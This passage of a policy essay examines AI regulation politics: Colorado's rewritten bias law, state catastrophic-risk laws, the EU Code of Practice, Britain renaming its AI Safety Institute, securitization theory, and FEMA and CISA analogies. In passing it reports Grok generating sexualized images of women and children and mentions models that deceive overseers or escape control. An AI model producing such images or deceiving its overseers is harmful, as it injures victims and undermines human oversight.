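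The first problems for Colorado's AI law came from Democrats. Governor Jared Polis invited legislators to revise the law on the day he signed it (LexBlog, 2026). The state's attorney general, Phil Weiser, joined technology companies in calling it unworkable (TSS Colorado's *AI bill heads to governor with bipartisan backing*). Legislators tried and failed to pass three different fixes in 2025, then postponed the law until June 30, 2026.

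In December 2025, President Trump ordered his administration to resist state AI laws that he considered burdensome. The order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), cites Colorado's law as its example of states forcing "ideological bias" into models. Trump argued that the law might force a model to produce false results to avoid treating protected groups differently. He told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states with onerous laws.

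Elon Musk's company xAI sued Colorado in April 2026, and the Justice Department moved to join the case. In a press release from the Justice Department (2026), the head of its civil rights division said that laws requiring companies to "infect their products with woke DEI ideology" are illegal. The department objected in particular to the law's exception for discrimination intended to increase diversity. On April 27 a federal magistrate judge blocked enforcement (McDermott's *Colorado AI law in flux* (2026)). The state had agreed to the block because legislators were about to rewrite the law.

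Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, in May. It requires companies to tell people when AI contributed to an adverse decision and let them request a human review. Bloomberg Law's *Overhaul of Colorado AI Bias Law Headed to Polis for Signature* (2026) reports that it omits the bias audits and the diversity provision that the Justice Department had challenged. The bill passed by a combined vote of 91–7, with support from the American Civil Liberties Union of Colorado and the state Chamber of Commerce. The state's main labor federation complained that it rolled back protections workers needed.

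Federal hostility probably sped up the rewrite, but Colorado had been trying to change the law since before Trump took office. Polis had even supported the federal moratorium on state AI laws (EPIC, *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*).

The December order is also the closest example of spillover in this legislative history. Trump cited Colorado's discrimination law as a reason to override state AI laws in general. He didn't name the California law, but he told officials to look for laws that might unconstitutionally force companies to disclose information, and a hostile lawyer could argue that mandatory safety reports do this. However, Trump's first complaint in the order was that companies would face 50 different sets of rules, and he could have made that argument without the Colorado law.

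### Comparing the results

| Law | What it covers | Votes | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Catastrophes; duty of care, shutdown capability, audits | Assembly 48–16; Senate 30–9 | Newsom vetoed it in 2024 |
| California SB 53 | Catastrophes; published plans and incident reports | Senate 29–8 | Became law in 2025 |
| New York RAISE Act | Catastrophes; published plans and incident reports | Wide margins in both houses | Became law in 2025, with amendments to follow |
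| Illinois SB 315 | Catastrophes; published plans, incident reports and audits | House 110–0; Senate 52–5 | Became law in 2026 |
| Colorado SB 24-205 | Discrimination in important decisions; duties to assess and prevent it | House 41–22; Senate 28–7 | Became law in 2024; legislators replaced it before it took effect |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | The same kinds of decisions; notice and human review | 91–7 in both houses combined | Became law in 2026 |

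The three catastrophic-risk laws that governors signed have lasted, while Colorado's first discrimination law never took effect. That fits the idea that contested subjects make a law more vulnerable, but the votes fit it less well. Colorado's first law won 80% of the votes cast in the state Senate, slightly more than the 77% SB 1047 won in its last California Senate vote. Colorado's replacement law won 93%, although it still regulates AI decisions about jobs and loans. In both states, a lighter law succeeded where a heavier one on the same subject had failed. This matches the record in Washington, which dislike of regulation explained better than anger about content did.

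Six laws from four states can support only limited conclusions. Democrats controlled the legislature and the governorship in all four, so the votes show little about what Republican majorities would accept. Lobbying also changed between 2024 and 2026, as companies became used to some of the requirements. Sponsors also chose the scope of their bills with passage in mind. Wiener designed SB 53 around the recommendations of the working group that Newsom had convened after vetoing SB 1047. If sponsors leave out contested rules whenever they expect trouble, the broad bills that reach a vote will tend to be in unusually friendly legislatures, which would make breadth seem less of an obstacle to passage than it is.

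None of the six laws covers catastrophes together with discrimination or offensive output, either. A better test would be a single text whose drafters added a contested harm to its scope, or removed one, while people were still deciding whether to accept the text.

### The EU's Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning large-scale harms to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. That definition is broad enough to include both pandemics and discrimination. In July 2025, the European Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice that sets out one way for companies to comply.

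The independent experts who wrote the code changed its list of risks as they went. Their first draft, from November 2024, included large-scale discrimination alongside weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, manipulation and the automation of AI research. By the third draft, in March 2025, they had moved discrimination to a list of additional risks for companies to consider. The final text specifies four systemic risks that every developer following the safety chapter must assess:

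- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation

Companies must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but the code gives each company more discretion to decide whether those harms are serious enough to count. Harmful manipulation is the closest of the four to a content rule, but it concerns models that change people's beliefs or behavior on a large scale, so it would not cover an insulting cartoon.

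The code also puts safety and security in a separate chapter from copyright and transparency. xAI signed only the safety chapter and criticized the copyright rules as overreach. Supporters of separation hope for this result, where a company that dislikes part of a package can still commit to the part on catastrophes. But the chapters xAI rejected weren't about offensive output.

Most other leading American developers signed the whole code. Meta refused to sign any of it, citing legal uncertainty and measures that went beyond the AI Act. Moving discrimination off the main list evidently wasn't enough to persuade Meta to sign. Nobody asked companies to sign the earlier version, so we can't tell whether the change persuaded any other company.

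### Content harms that unite the parties

American politicians have been much less divided about sexual images. Around the start of 2026, people were using xAI's chatbot Grok to "undress" women and children in photographs. *Attorney General Raoul Demands Action from xAI* (Illinois Attorney General, 2026) cites an analysis that found Grok producing about 6,700 sexually suggestive images an hour over one 24-hour period.

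On January 13, the US Senate unanimously passed the Defiance Act, which would let victims of sexual deepfakes sue the people who create them (Bloomberg Law's *US Senate Targets Sexual Deepfakes Amid Furor Over Grok Images* (2026)). Later that month, 35 attorneys general from both parties demanded that xAI do more to stop Grok from making such images. Pennsylvania's Republican attorney general co-led the effort (Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Co-Leads Letter to xAI* (2026)).

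These officials wanted a chatbot to refuse more requests. Three months later, the Justice Department sided with xAI against Colorado and accused the state of trying to put ideology into AI. Both episodes involved xAI, but the rules were very different, and Republicans readily distinguished between them.

Protecting children from chatbots has similar appeal. California regulates companion chatbots, with extra requirements when a company knows that a user is a minor. In Congress, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal have worked on catastrophic risks and child safety through separate bills. They introduced a bill in September 2025 to test advanced models for dangers such as loss of control, and another in October to keep AI companions away from minors.

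Utah legislators considered the AI Transparency Act, which, according to the German Marshall Fund, would combine safety rules like California's with a requirement that developers publish plans for protecting children.

A popular child-safety bill can still fail to become law. In October 2025, two weeks after signing SB 53, Newsom vetoed a bill that would have set stricter rules for children's chatbots. The founder of the group behind the bill then proposed a ballot measure to enact the vetoed protections. OpenAI responded with a rival measure and later pledged $10 million to a political committee that campaigns on AI and child safety. Companies as well as their critics take up an issue this popular, and a company can support protections for children without supporting stricter rules on catastrophic risks.

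### Child safety and the moratorium

Concern for children may nonetheless have helped catastrophic-risk laws in July 2025, when the Senate rejected the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. The moratorium would have threatened SB 53 and the RAISE Act, neither of which had yet become law.

There is fairly good evidence that child safety mattered. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, one of the two people who negotiated a five-year compromise version with an exception for child-safety laws, abandoned it just before the vote. She argued that it could still let technology companies exploit children, and that Congress should first pass the Kids Online Safety Act, which would require online platforms to protect minors.

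Forty attorneys general and hundreds of state legislators also opposed the moratorium, many of them for reasons that had little to do with children. Republicans who cared about states' rights would probably have opposed it even if it had fully exempted child safety laws. Concern about child safety helped defeat the moratorium, but nobody can say whether it would have survived without that objection.

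People who opposed the moratorium protected SB 53 even if they didn't like it or know about it. The moratorium's sponsors had grouped popular and unfamiliar laws together by threatening them all with a single measure. Supporters of catastrophic-risk laws benefited from a broad coalition without having to agree on a shared agenda or call everything "AI safety".

Trump's December order partly undid that grouping. He told his advisers to draft a federal law that would override, or preempt, conflicting state AI laws, but not state laws that protect children. He made no such exception for laws on catastrophic risk. SB 53 would have been an obvious candidate for an exception if narrow scope were enough to protect a law from the administration.

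In June 2026 the White House offered Congress a more direct trade. According to *White House offers to trade state AI preemption for federal online safety* (Stan, 2026), it would support the Kids Online Safety Act, federal age verification and a bill against unauthorized digital replicas of people in return for blocking state AI laws. Free speech groups objected, which shows that even child protection becomes contested when it involves checking everyone's age. But the offer met a condition that senators like Blackburn had set a year earlier. If they accept, catastrophic-risk laws could lose some of the allies who saved them in 2025.

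Other proposals offer different safety measures in exchange for preempting state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft that one safety group rejected as too weak on the "dangers of advanced AI". Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reports that by September, Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, while also overriding state laws. SB 53 gives no official the power to block a model. People who work on catastrophic risk might therefore favor the Senate bill even if states lost some of their own protections for children, and the parents who supported the RAISE Act would then have reason to feel abandoned.

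## Whether renaming safety as security wins support

Some governments have responded to the trouble with "AI safety" by changing the name. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the United States removed "safety" from its institute's name a few months later. "Security" suggests weapons and crime, so it might protect work on catastrophes from arguments about offensive pictures. Scholars of international relations have debated since the 1980s what happens when people apply the word to new problems, and their arguments give reasons to expect both gains and losses from the new name.

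### How an issue becomes a security threat

Securitization theory describes how people come to accept an issue as a threat to survival that justifies exceptional measures. In the 1995 essay *Securitization and Desecuritization*, the political scientist Ole Wæver treats "security" as a speech act, an utterance that performs an action, such as naming a ship. An official who calls a problem a security matter claims a special right to do whatever is necessary to stop it.

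Wæver developed the theory with Barry Buzan and Jaap de Wilde in a 1998 book, *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*. In their version, a securitizing actor, usually a political leader, declares that something, called the referent object, faces a threat to its existence. If an audience accepts the claim, the actor can take measures that would be unacceptable in normal politics. *Conceptualizing Security*, published by E-International Relations, explains that this makes security a matter of how people handle a threat. An exaggerated danger can become a security issue even when a real one does not.

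The pathogen and the cartoon get different distances through these steps.

| Step | Help with making a pathogen | A cartoon mocking a religious minority |
|---|---|---|
| An actor declares a threat | A minister warns that AI could help terrorists start a plague | A minister warns that AI is spreading contempt for the minority |
| Something's survival is at stake | The population, and perhaps the state | The minority's identity and place in society |
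| The audience accepts this | Probably, though people disagree about the likelihood and the cost of precautions | Probably not, since many people see a lawful joke or fear censorship more |
| Exceptional measures follow | Classified tests, or a power to block a model | A ban on lawful images, which would divide people further |

The cartoon fails as a security issue mainly because the audience doesn't accept it as one. The theory doesn't exclude it, since LibreTexts' *The Basics of Securitisation Theory* lists society as one of five sectors that can face threats, with identity as the thing to protect. Opponents of content rules can also use security language for the opposite purpose, as Trump did when he called DEI "an existential threat to reliable AI", although the measure that followed was only a purchasing rule.

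Governments have used alarming language about AI and bioweapons, but they have mostly responded with voluntary tests and ordinary laws like California's SB 53. Calling the problem "security" might help them go further, if a lack of urgency is what has held them back.

### The dispute over stretching "security"

Around the end of the Cold War, several writers wanted national security to cover environmental damage as well as war. CNAS's *Reading Old Magazines* (2009) describes a dispute between Jessica Tuchman Mathews, who wrote "Redefining Security", and Daniel Deudney, who opposed linking the environment to national security. The idea appealed partly because national security commands money and attention. In a 1991 magazine article, Deudney acknowledged that Congress had just adopted a $200 million proposal to use military facilities for environmental monitoring and research.

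Deudney thought linking the environment to national security was a mistake. People who pollute seldom mean harm, and they usually hurt their own country as well as others. Armies are secretive and hierarchical, while protecting the environment means changing how ordinary people farm and build. Deudney also expected the urgency to wear off, and he blamed the energy crisis of the 1970s for expensive "crash" programs that failed. He added that if the emotional appeal of national security could transfer to the environment, so could its less benign associations. This is the same spillover that people now fear for AI, with the military as its source.

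Others worried more that broadening "security" would dilute the term. Walt (1991), in *The Renaissance of Security Studies*, defined the field as the study of the threat, use and control of military force. He argued that counting pollution, disease, child abuse and recessions as security threats would make the field less coherent and each problem harder to solve. Paris (2001), in *Human Security*, similarly criticized "human security", which had become a popular term for threats to people's welfare, as "so vague that it verges on meaninglessness" and of little use to policymakers choosing between priorities. But he was willing to keep it as the name of a broad category of research, much as Critch wanted to keep "AI safety" as a broad principle.

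Walt and Paris were mostly concerned with clear thinking, and a vague word can still be popular. Judging by the $200 million, stretching "security" sometimes brings in money. The political harm they had in mind would come later, when officials had to choose between problems that all had the same label. The Wilson Quarterly's *A Greening of National Security?* summarizes the argument of a critic named Levy, who expected officials to choose badly because the public's ranking of environmental risks has little to do with how serious they are.

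Wæver agreed that a wider meaning of security would expand until it covered all of politics. He also argued, more unusually, that many problems, however serious, are better handled without the label, and his slogan was "less security, more politics". Security has traditionally been about one side imposing its will on another, so the word leads people to look for an enemy and to expect the state to defend them. It also favors whoever is already in power. During the Cold War, Eastern European governments used security as an excuse to suppress almost any contact with the West, while Western governments that wanted change tried to persuade them to treat fewer things as security threats.

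Applied to AI, Walt's argument implies that a narrow label helps work on catastrophes. If the label no longer covered bias and offensive speech, warnings about pathogens should become more credible and attract more money, better access to models and steadier political support. People who wanted to widen "security" would predict that a broad label helps the added subjects, because bias would get more attention as a security problem than as a question of fairness. Both could be right if bias gained support at the expense of pathogens. Wæver's theory suggests that a narrow security label could win over officials but give outside experts and the public less say.

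### Britain's AI Security Institute

The British institute started with a broad agenda. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) lists four priorities for early tests: capabilities that help with weapons or cyberattacks, effects on society such as biased output and discrimination, the strength of safeguards, and loss of control. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak wanted the institute to explore everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme risks.

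Peter Kyle, the technology secretary in the Labour government that followed Sunak's, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference on February 14, 2025. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, a press release issued that day, says the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". It also announces a criminal misuse team that will work with the Home Office on subjects including AI-made images of child sexual abuse.

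| Subject | Testing priorities in 2023 | After the renaming |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Included | Included |
| Cyberattacks | Included | Included |
| Loss of control | Included | Not in the press release, but Kyle mentioned it ten days later |
| Fraud | Not named, though cybercrime was | Included |
| Child sexual abuse | Not named | Included, with a new team |
| Bias and discrimination | Included | Excluded |
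| Freedom of speech | Not named | Excluded |

The new "security" label did not separate catastrophic harms from content harms. It covered abuse images, which are a content harm, and fraud, which is a crime but not a catastrophe. Wæver reserved "security" for threats that could overturn a country's political order, which neither of these could do. Walt gave child abuse as an example of what the word should not cover.

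Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) suggests that the institute kept harms with a clear perpetrator. That explanation fits the press release well but not loss of control, where the danger comes from the model. A better one is that Kyle kept harms nearly everyone condemns, including some kinds of content, and removed contested content rules, though the division is only rough.

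Bias did not fit neatly into the second category, though. Meyer (2025) notes in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* that the institute had looked at whether AI might reinforce social biases in transport and emergency services. An ambulance system that serves some neighborhoods badly could kill people, and few people would defend it on free speech grounds.

### Whether the work changed

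Kyle said in the press release that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said the institute had focused on security from the start. In a written statement to Parliament, *AI Security Institute* (2025), Kyle added that the new name reflected priorities the team had "always focussed on".

Meyer disputes this, because Sunak had given the institute the job of studying effects on society and it had invited grant applications on them. Ayesha Bhatti, a critic with different priorities, was closer to Kyle's view. In ITIF's *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions* (2025), she complained that the government was "doubling down" on an existing focus on narrow risks when it could have created an institute to promote good uses of AI. The institute may well have spent most of its effort on extreme risks while doing some work on bias, but the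 new team and the excluded subject are still changes.

Meyer also thought the institute no longer appeared to focus on loss of control, and the Center for AI Policy compared studying only misuse to worrying about an airplane's pilot while ignoring the airplane. Kyle (2025) addressed this concern in a February 24 letter to Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science committee. He cited that year's International AI Safety Report, which warned that risks might come from the models themselves, and said the country could not afford to ignore them. He also said that other parts of his department were dealing with bias through the Fairness Innovation Challenge and work on checking AI products.

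The announcement did not reassure the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies how AI and data affect society. Say's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* quotes its associate director, Michael Birtwistle, who welcomed action on crime but was "deeply concerned" that the government had explicitly removed bias from the AI Security Institute's scope. He said it was unclear who would now deal with harms that the government had promised to tackle.

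Birtwistle called the narrower focus "out of step with what the public wants and expects", while Kyle told Onwurah that the new name brought the institute into line with public expectations. Neither cited a poll. The survey by Jungherr and Rauchfleisch slightly favors Birtwistle's view, since Americans in it rated bias mitigation almost as highly as safety. But the respondents were rating features of AI services, and none of them was British.

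In The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, Birtwistle also warned that ignoring biased systems could turn the public against AI, citing scandals in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain. This spillover is the opposite of the one that worries people focused on catastrophes. A narrow institute might then lose support because of harms it had refused to study.

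### What the new name brought

The renaming came with a new team and closer ties to the defense establishment, but the announcement promised no extra money. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) reports that Britain announced £100 million in early 2023 for the Foundation Model Taskforce, which later became the institute. That money came before the institute had either name, so it can't show which name attracts more funding.

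Access to models is no better evidence that the new name helped. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in the press release that his company would "continue to work closely" with the institute on evaluating AI, so the relationship predated the new name. The institute had also kept its political backing when Labour replaced the Conservatives in 2024. Kraus reports that the government was still delaying AI legislation in August 2025, six months after the change, so the new name had not quickly brought new legal powers.

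The new name may have been meant mainly for an audience in Washington. Kyle announced it in the week that Vice President Vance dismissed "hand-wringing about safety" in Paris, and Meyer saw it as part of a British strategy of aligning with Trump. Kyle was also trying to persuade the British that AI would bring growth, and told Axios (2025) that it was a technology "to supercharge, not suppress". If the purpose was to stop American officials and companies from turning against the institute, the name could have succeeded without any visible gain, because nobody can observe how they would have treated an institute that still had "safety" in its title.

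The American case is a poor test of the word "security" because the new name didn't include it. In June 2025 the US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Kraus notes that its new duties included guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, a duty missing from its original mandate. Announcing the change, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained that people had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security", which suggests he didn't take a security label as proof that content rules were gone.

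In March 2025, WIRED reported that a revised agreement for the institute's research partners had already stopped mentioning "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness". The revision thus removed the terms that each camp preferred. The institute still continued its program for testing models for dangerous capabilities, and by May 2026 the program was growing.

The growth of that program shows that work on catastrophic harms can survive without the word "safety". It is much weaker evidence that dropping the word helped, because the hacking skills of Anthropic's Mythos model had just given officials a strong reason to want tests, whatever the institute was called.

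### The G7 statements

Kraus's history of G7 statements suggests that leaders stopped talking about catastrophic and content harms at about the same time, as we would expect if the two lose support as a bundle. The group's AI statements from 2016 to 2018 were mostly optimistic. In 2023, after ChatGPT's release, its members agreed on a voluntary code of conduct that asked developers to test for biological threats and for models that could copy themselves. The code also touched on misinformation, diversity and climate change.

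In June 2025 the G7 leaders issued a Statement on AI for Prosperity that did not use the word "safety". They mentioned neither AI-assisted biological threats nor deepfake fraud. Their main remaining worries were the strain on power grids and the risk that some people would miss out on AI.

Kraus suggests how a dispute about content could have contributed. He describes a belief among some Republicans that "AI safety" is often a euphemism for left-wing social policy, and quotes Senator Ted Cruz accusing a nonprofit of promoting safety standards that matched "Biden-era censorship". An administration that suspected this might avoid any international discussion of AI risk, even if only a small part of it was politically sensitive. This could explain why Trump's officials kept bioweapons tests in their own plan a month after the summit, since they could choose what went into that plan but had to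 agree on a G7 text with governments that might want to restore the parts they disliked.

The omission of deepfake fraud counts against this explanation. Fraud is a crime that all seven governments want to stop, so they are unlikely to have left it out because of anger about contested content rules. Its absence suggests that the leaders wanted to talk about growth and dropped risks of every kind.

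The timing also points to other causes. France joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding EU rules for general-purpose models in late 2023, before the Gemini pictures and a year before Trump's election. Kraus links France's change of position to Mistral, a start-up whose co-founder Cédric O, a former minister, warned that the costs of the rules could kill the company. Governments with their own AI companies to protect had a reason to play down the risks, regardless of the label used.

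### What "safety" sits beside in official texts

The word a government chooses may matter less than what that government already associates with it. In *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, Guo and Zhang (2026) analyzed official AI policy documents published by the EU, the United States and China between 2023 and 2025, including the EU's AI Act, Biden's Executive Order 14110 and China's Global AI Governance Initiative.

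Guo and Zhang moved a window of 15 words along each text and counted which terms appeared in it together. They then scored each pair with a measure called normalized pointwise mutual information (NPMI):

NPMI(*x*, *y*) = ln[*p*(*x*, *y*) ÷ (*p*(*x*) × *p*(*y*))] ÷ −ln *p*(*x*, *y*)

Here *p*(*x*) is the share of windows that contain the term *x*, and *p*(*x*, *y*) is the share that contain both *x* and *y*. A score of 0 means the two terms appear together no more often than by chance, and 1 means they always appear together. Guo and Zhang also linked the terms in a network and measured each term's influence by how well connected its neighbors were.

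| Place | Terms closest to "safety" | Some of the most influential terms | What Guo and Zhang conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Health (0.52), security (0.32) | Conformity assessment, notified body | AI is a product that officials certify |
| United States | Robustness (0.38), reliability (0.34) | Education, employment, finance | AI is a system whose performance companies improve |
| China | Stability (0.24), testing (0.23) | Generated content, labeling | AI is infrastructure that the state keeps stable |

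They conclude that these governments use the same words for the different things they govern, which makes international agreements on "AI safety" look more substantial than they are.

The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", and the most influential terms in the Chinese network concern what AI systems generate and how companies label it. A government can evidently treat control of content as part of security. British ministers decided to exclude bias and free speech, but the word "security" did not require them to.

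The American result is much less reliable than the European link with health, which rests on 715 shared windows. "Safety" appeared in 280 American windows, "robustness" in 15, and both in 14. The published scores imply about 2,010 windows in total, so chance would have put the two words together in about two. The score of 0.38 is ln(14 ÷ 2.09), or 1.90, divided by −ln(14 ÷ 2,010), or 4.97. But if the window moves one word at a time, a word that occurs only once will fall into exactly 15 windows. "Robustness" therefore probably occurred once, right next to "safety". "Reliability" also appeared in 15 windows and shared 12 of them with "safety", so it probably occurred once too, about three words away.

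Guo and Zhang also assume that all three governments have securitized AI. They did not check whether audiences accepted the threat or whether exceptional measures followed. In the American texts, "security" was only weakly linked to "safety", with a score of 0.15. They acknowledge that official documents may differ from what officials do. The study has no data on public or political support.

### The costs of a security name

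Secrecy is the most predictable drawback of the security label. Walt, who wanted security studies to stay focused on war, complained that classified information made it hard for outsiders to check official claims, and that defense contractors and the Defense Department supported consultants whose work was often closer to propaganda than scholarship. AI testing could develop similar problems. The National Security Agency's tests under Trump's June 2026 order are classified, so independent researchers can't check how the agency decides which models the order covers.

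Some of this secrecy is justified whatever the institute is called. A published test of whether a chatbot helps with a pathogen could help somebody make one, and the British government said in 2023 that only governments could run certain tests because they required very sensitive knowledge. But secrecy could also spread to results that the public could safely see. Heidy Khlaaf (2025), chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, warned after the British renaming that superficial checks "under the banner of security" could lead to military use of systems that were not ready. She wanted evaluators to be independent of industry partnerships. Kyle had announced a partnership with Anthropic on the same day as the new name.

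A security frame can also encourage rivalry. Deudney worried that Americans who saw pollution as a security threat would blame Brazil for cutting down its forests and forget about their own. An American who sees AI as a security threat might worry about Chinese models and overlook the chance of losing control of an American one. The effect isn't inevitable, since Kraus reports that Britain held its first AI dialogue with China in the months after the renaming. Wæver's objection that security requires a hostile will may apply less to AI than to pollution, because a model that deceives its overseers behaves rather like an adversary.

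Fear of a rival can be used to justify taking more risks. In 2025, NATO published a summary of a plan to bring new technologies into use within 24 months of identifying a need. The summary refers to winning "the technology adoption race" and treats some risk in buying and approving new technologies as inherent in moving fast. A defense ministry could agree that AI is a security matter and still decide that the greatest danger is adopting it too slowly.

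People who persuade a government to treat AI as a security matter can't control whom it identifies as the threat. Wæver wrote that power holders can always use the security label to gain control over an issue. The Pentagon did something like this in early 2026, when it declared Anthropic a supply chain risk during their dispute over military uses of Claude.

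## Public agencies that took on a second mission

The British and American AI institutes changed their names only in 2025, too recently to show whether a narrower mission protects an agency in the long run. Some US programs have longer records. Civil defense programs prepared for nuclear war and also helped after floods and storms. The federal cybersecurity agency dealt with both hacking and false claims about elections, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) studied gunshot wounds alongside other injuries. Opponents of PEPFAR, the US program against HIV abroad, accused it of promoting abortion. These cases show what can happen when one institution has, or seems to have, two missions. They are weaker evidence about the effect of names, because nobody changed only the name while keeping the missions together.

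### Civil defense and natural disasters

Of the four, civil defense most closely resembles work on AI catastrophes. A nuclear attack would have been far worse than any flood, but the United States had never suffered one, and most people preferred not to think about it. Congress created a permanent program with the Federal Civil Defense Act of 1950, which covered enemy attacks but not natural disasters.

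Roberts (2014) argues in *The Lessons of Civil Defense Federalism for the Homeland Security Era* that it was hard to win support for preparing for an attack from overseas unless the preparations also had some everyday use. By 1955, 39 states and the District of Columbia allowed their civil defense programs to respond to other hazards, including natural disasters. The same warning systems, evacuation plans and command centers could be used in a hurricane or a bombing. Officials later called this "dual use".

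Preparations that were useful only in a nuclear war did much worse. In March 1960, Congress heard that 35 states and 66 cities had reported a total of just 1,565 home fallout shelters. By October 1962, North Carolina had licensed public shelter spaces for only 2.8% of its residents.

Everyday disasters also gave the public a chance to see civil defense fail. In October 1962 the Columbus Day Storm, which killed 40 people in all, hit Portland, Oregon, and critics asked where civil defense had been. The city closed its civil defense agency the following year, even though the Cuban missile crisis had brought a risk of nuclear war in the same month as the storm. The fire and police departments took over tasks such as running the underground command center.

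*Our Missing Shield* (Yoshpe 1981), a history written for the federal government, describes how the Ford administration tried in 1975 to separate preparation for nuclear attack from preparation for natural disasters. The administration asked for $71 million for civil defense in fiscal 1977, down from about $85 million, and wanted to stop paying for things that states needed mainly for natural disasters. The associations of state and local civil defense directors called this unacceptable. John Davis, who ran the federal program, warned Congress that many states and cities might stop planning for nuclear war altogether, because they considered defense against attack a federal responsibility and didn't want to spend their own money on that alone. In July 1976 Congress wrote dual use into the law and restored most of the money.

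This is good evidence that covering everyday disasters helped the catastrophic program survive, since the program's allies protested as soon as somebody tried to remove that work. But Davis was defending his own budget, and Congress acted before anyone could find out whether the states would have quit.

The program that survived was also weak. Planners thought evacuating the cities in a crisis could save up to 100 million lives, but by 1979 they had made only a modest start on the plans. In 1976, Davis's agency rated the typical community's readiness between C and D on a scale from A to E, where C was the minimum acceptable level. Yoshpe concludes that after three decades the country had "only a marginal" program. He mostly blames the indifference of presidents and Congress, and doesn't suggest that work on storms had used up the effort.

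### What happened inside FEMA

President Carter created the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) in 1979 to handle both kinds of emergency. According to the Hoover Institution, FEMA brought together more than 100 programs, partly because state and local leaders were tired of dealing with a jumble of federal agencies.

In its early years, FEMA gave much of its attention to preparing for nuclear attack. The National Academy of Public Administration's *Coping with Catastrophe* (1993) examined the agency after its poor response to Hurricane Andrew in August 1992. The directorate responsible for national security emergencies had about 38% of FEMA's staff and 27% of its budget, excluding the disaster relief fund. Its planners and communications equipment could have been very useful in Florida, but FEMA didn't make full use of them. The directorate did most of its work in secret, and FEMA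 required security clearances for nearly 1,900 employees, although an internal review estimated that about 300 would be enough.

FEMA had therefore put the two missions in one agency without getting much of the benefit. The academy recommended moving responsibility for the main national security programs to the Defense Department, while letting FEMA operate some of the equipment and use it for any hazard. Different agencies would then have been responsible for the two missions while sharing equipment, much as a biosecurity institute and a company's content team might use the same methods for training refusals.

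FEMA's new director, James Lee Witt, who had run emergency services in Arkansas, chose a different solution. In November 1993 he folded the nuclear work into preparation for "all hazards", which in practice meant mostly natural disasters, according to *How FEMA Could Lose America's Next Great War* (Lucie, 2019). His 18-page plan never mentioned civil defense. It broke up a directorate of 1,019 employees who had worked mainly on civil defense and on mobilizing the country for war. Two years later, FEMA had the equivalent of 4.5 positions for preparing the nation's resources for a national security emergency. The two figures don't cover quite the same work, but the drop was clearly large. In 1994 Congress replaced the old civil defense provisions with a law on preparedness for all hazards (Justia, *1994 US Code*).

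Lucie wants to revive civil defense, and he describes Witt's decision as the end of a long struggle in which states tried to use nuclear defense money for storms. That supports the view that the everyday mission displaced the catastrophic one. But Lucie also blames the end of the Cold War. A separate nuclear agency would have lost its main enemy too, and it might have closed sooner without hurricanes to justify its budget.

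Disaster relief probably gave states a reason to support civil defense while the Soviet threat lasted, then became the main mission when the threat faded. The phrase "all hazards" made this shift easier, because Witt could drop most of the nuclear work without closing FEMA or appearing to narrow its mission. An AI office with one budget for "all AI harms" could similarly drop most of its work on catastrophic risks after a few years without a catastrophe, unless its funders set aside money for that work.

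Hardly anyone objected to flood relief, so the case can't show how a contested second mission would have affected public support. If hostility spread at all, it spread from nuclear civil defense to flood relief. A former insider recalls in Truthout's *FEMA and Disaster* that the public often ridiculed the agency when nuclear civil defense was at its height. When an agency's plans for a catastrophe sound absurd, they can embarrass the staff who do its ordinary work.

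### CISA and election falsehoods

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) comes much closer to the combination people fear for AI. Congress created it in 2018, during Trump's first term, to protect infrastructure such as pipelines and voting systems. It also worked against false claims about elections. Federal efforts against such claims had begun in response to Russia's interference in the 2016 election, according to Michigan Public's *Efforts to fight foreign influence and protect elections in question under Trump* (2025).

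CISA became controversial when its work extended to Americans' speech. MRC Free Speech America (2025), a conservative campaign group, says that in 2020 CISA encouraged local election officials to flag social media posts and passed their complaints to the platforms. A report published by the Senate Commerce Committee accuses the agency of ignoring the difference between foreign and domestic speech. CISA's officials have repeatedly denied censoring anyone, according to CBS News. In 2024 the Supreme Court threw out a lawsuit over the government's contacts with social media companies.

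Three former officials told CBS News that the backlash had already led CISA to cut back its conversations with the platforms in 2021. The accusation continued after the agency had stopped much of the conduct that provoked it. At her confirmation hearing in January 2025, Kristi Noem, Trump's choice to run the department that oversees CISA, said that the agency had "gotten far off mission" and should stop meddling with misinformation (quoted in the Daily Herald).

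The following month, CISA put on leave employees who had worked on disinformation and foreign influence, according to a statement quoted by Defense One (2025). The cuts also went beyond this contested work. The agency put ten regional election security advisers on leave, and the Brennan Center reports that CISA paused its election security work and stopped funding a center that helped state and local officials defend against cyber and physical attacks. These technical services would have been useful even to an official with no interest in what people posted online.

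By November 2025 the agency was largely absent from elections in several states, according to OPB's *Big changes to the agency charged with securing elections* (2025). In earlier years it had warned officials about foreign threats and helped them rehearse for emergencies such as bomb threats on election day.

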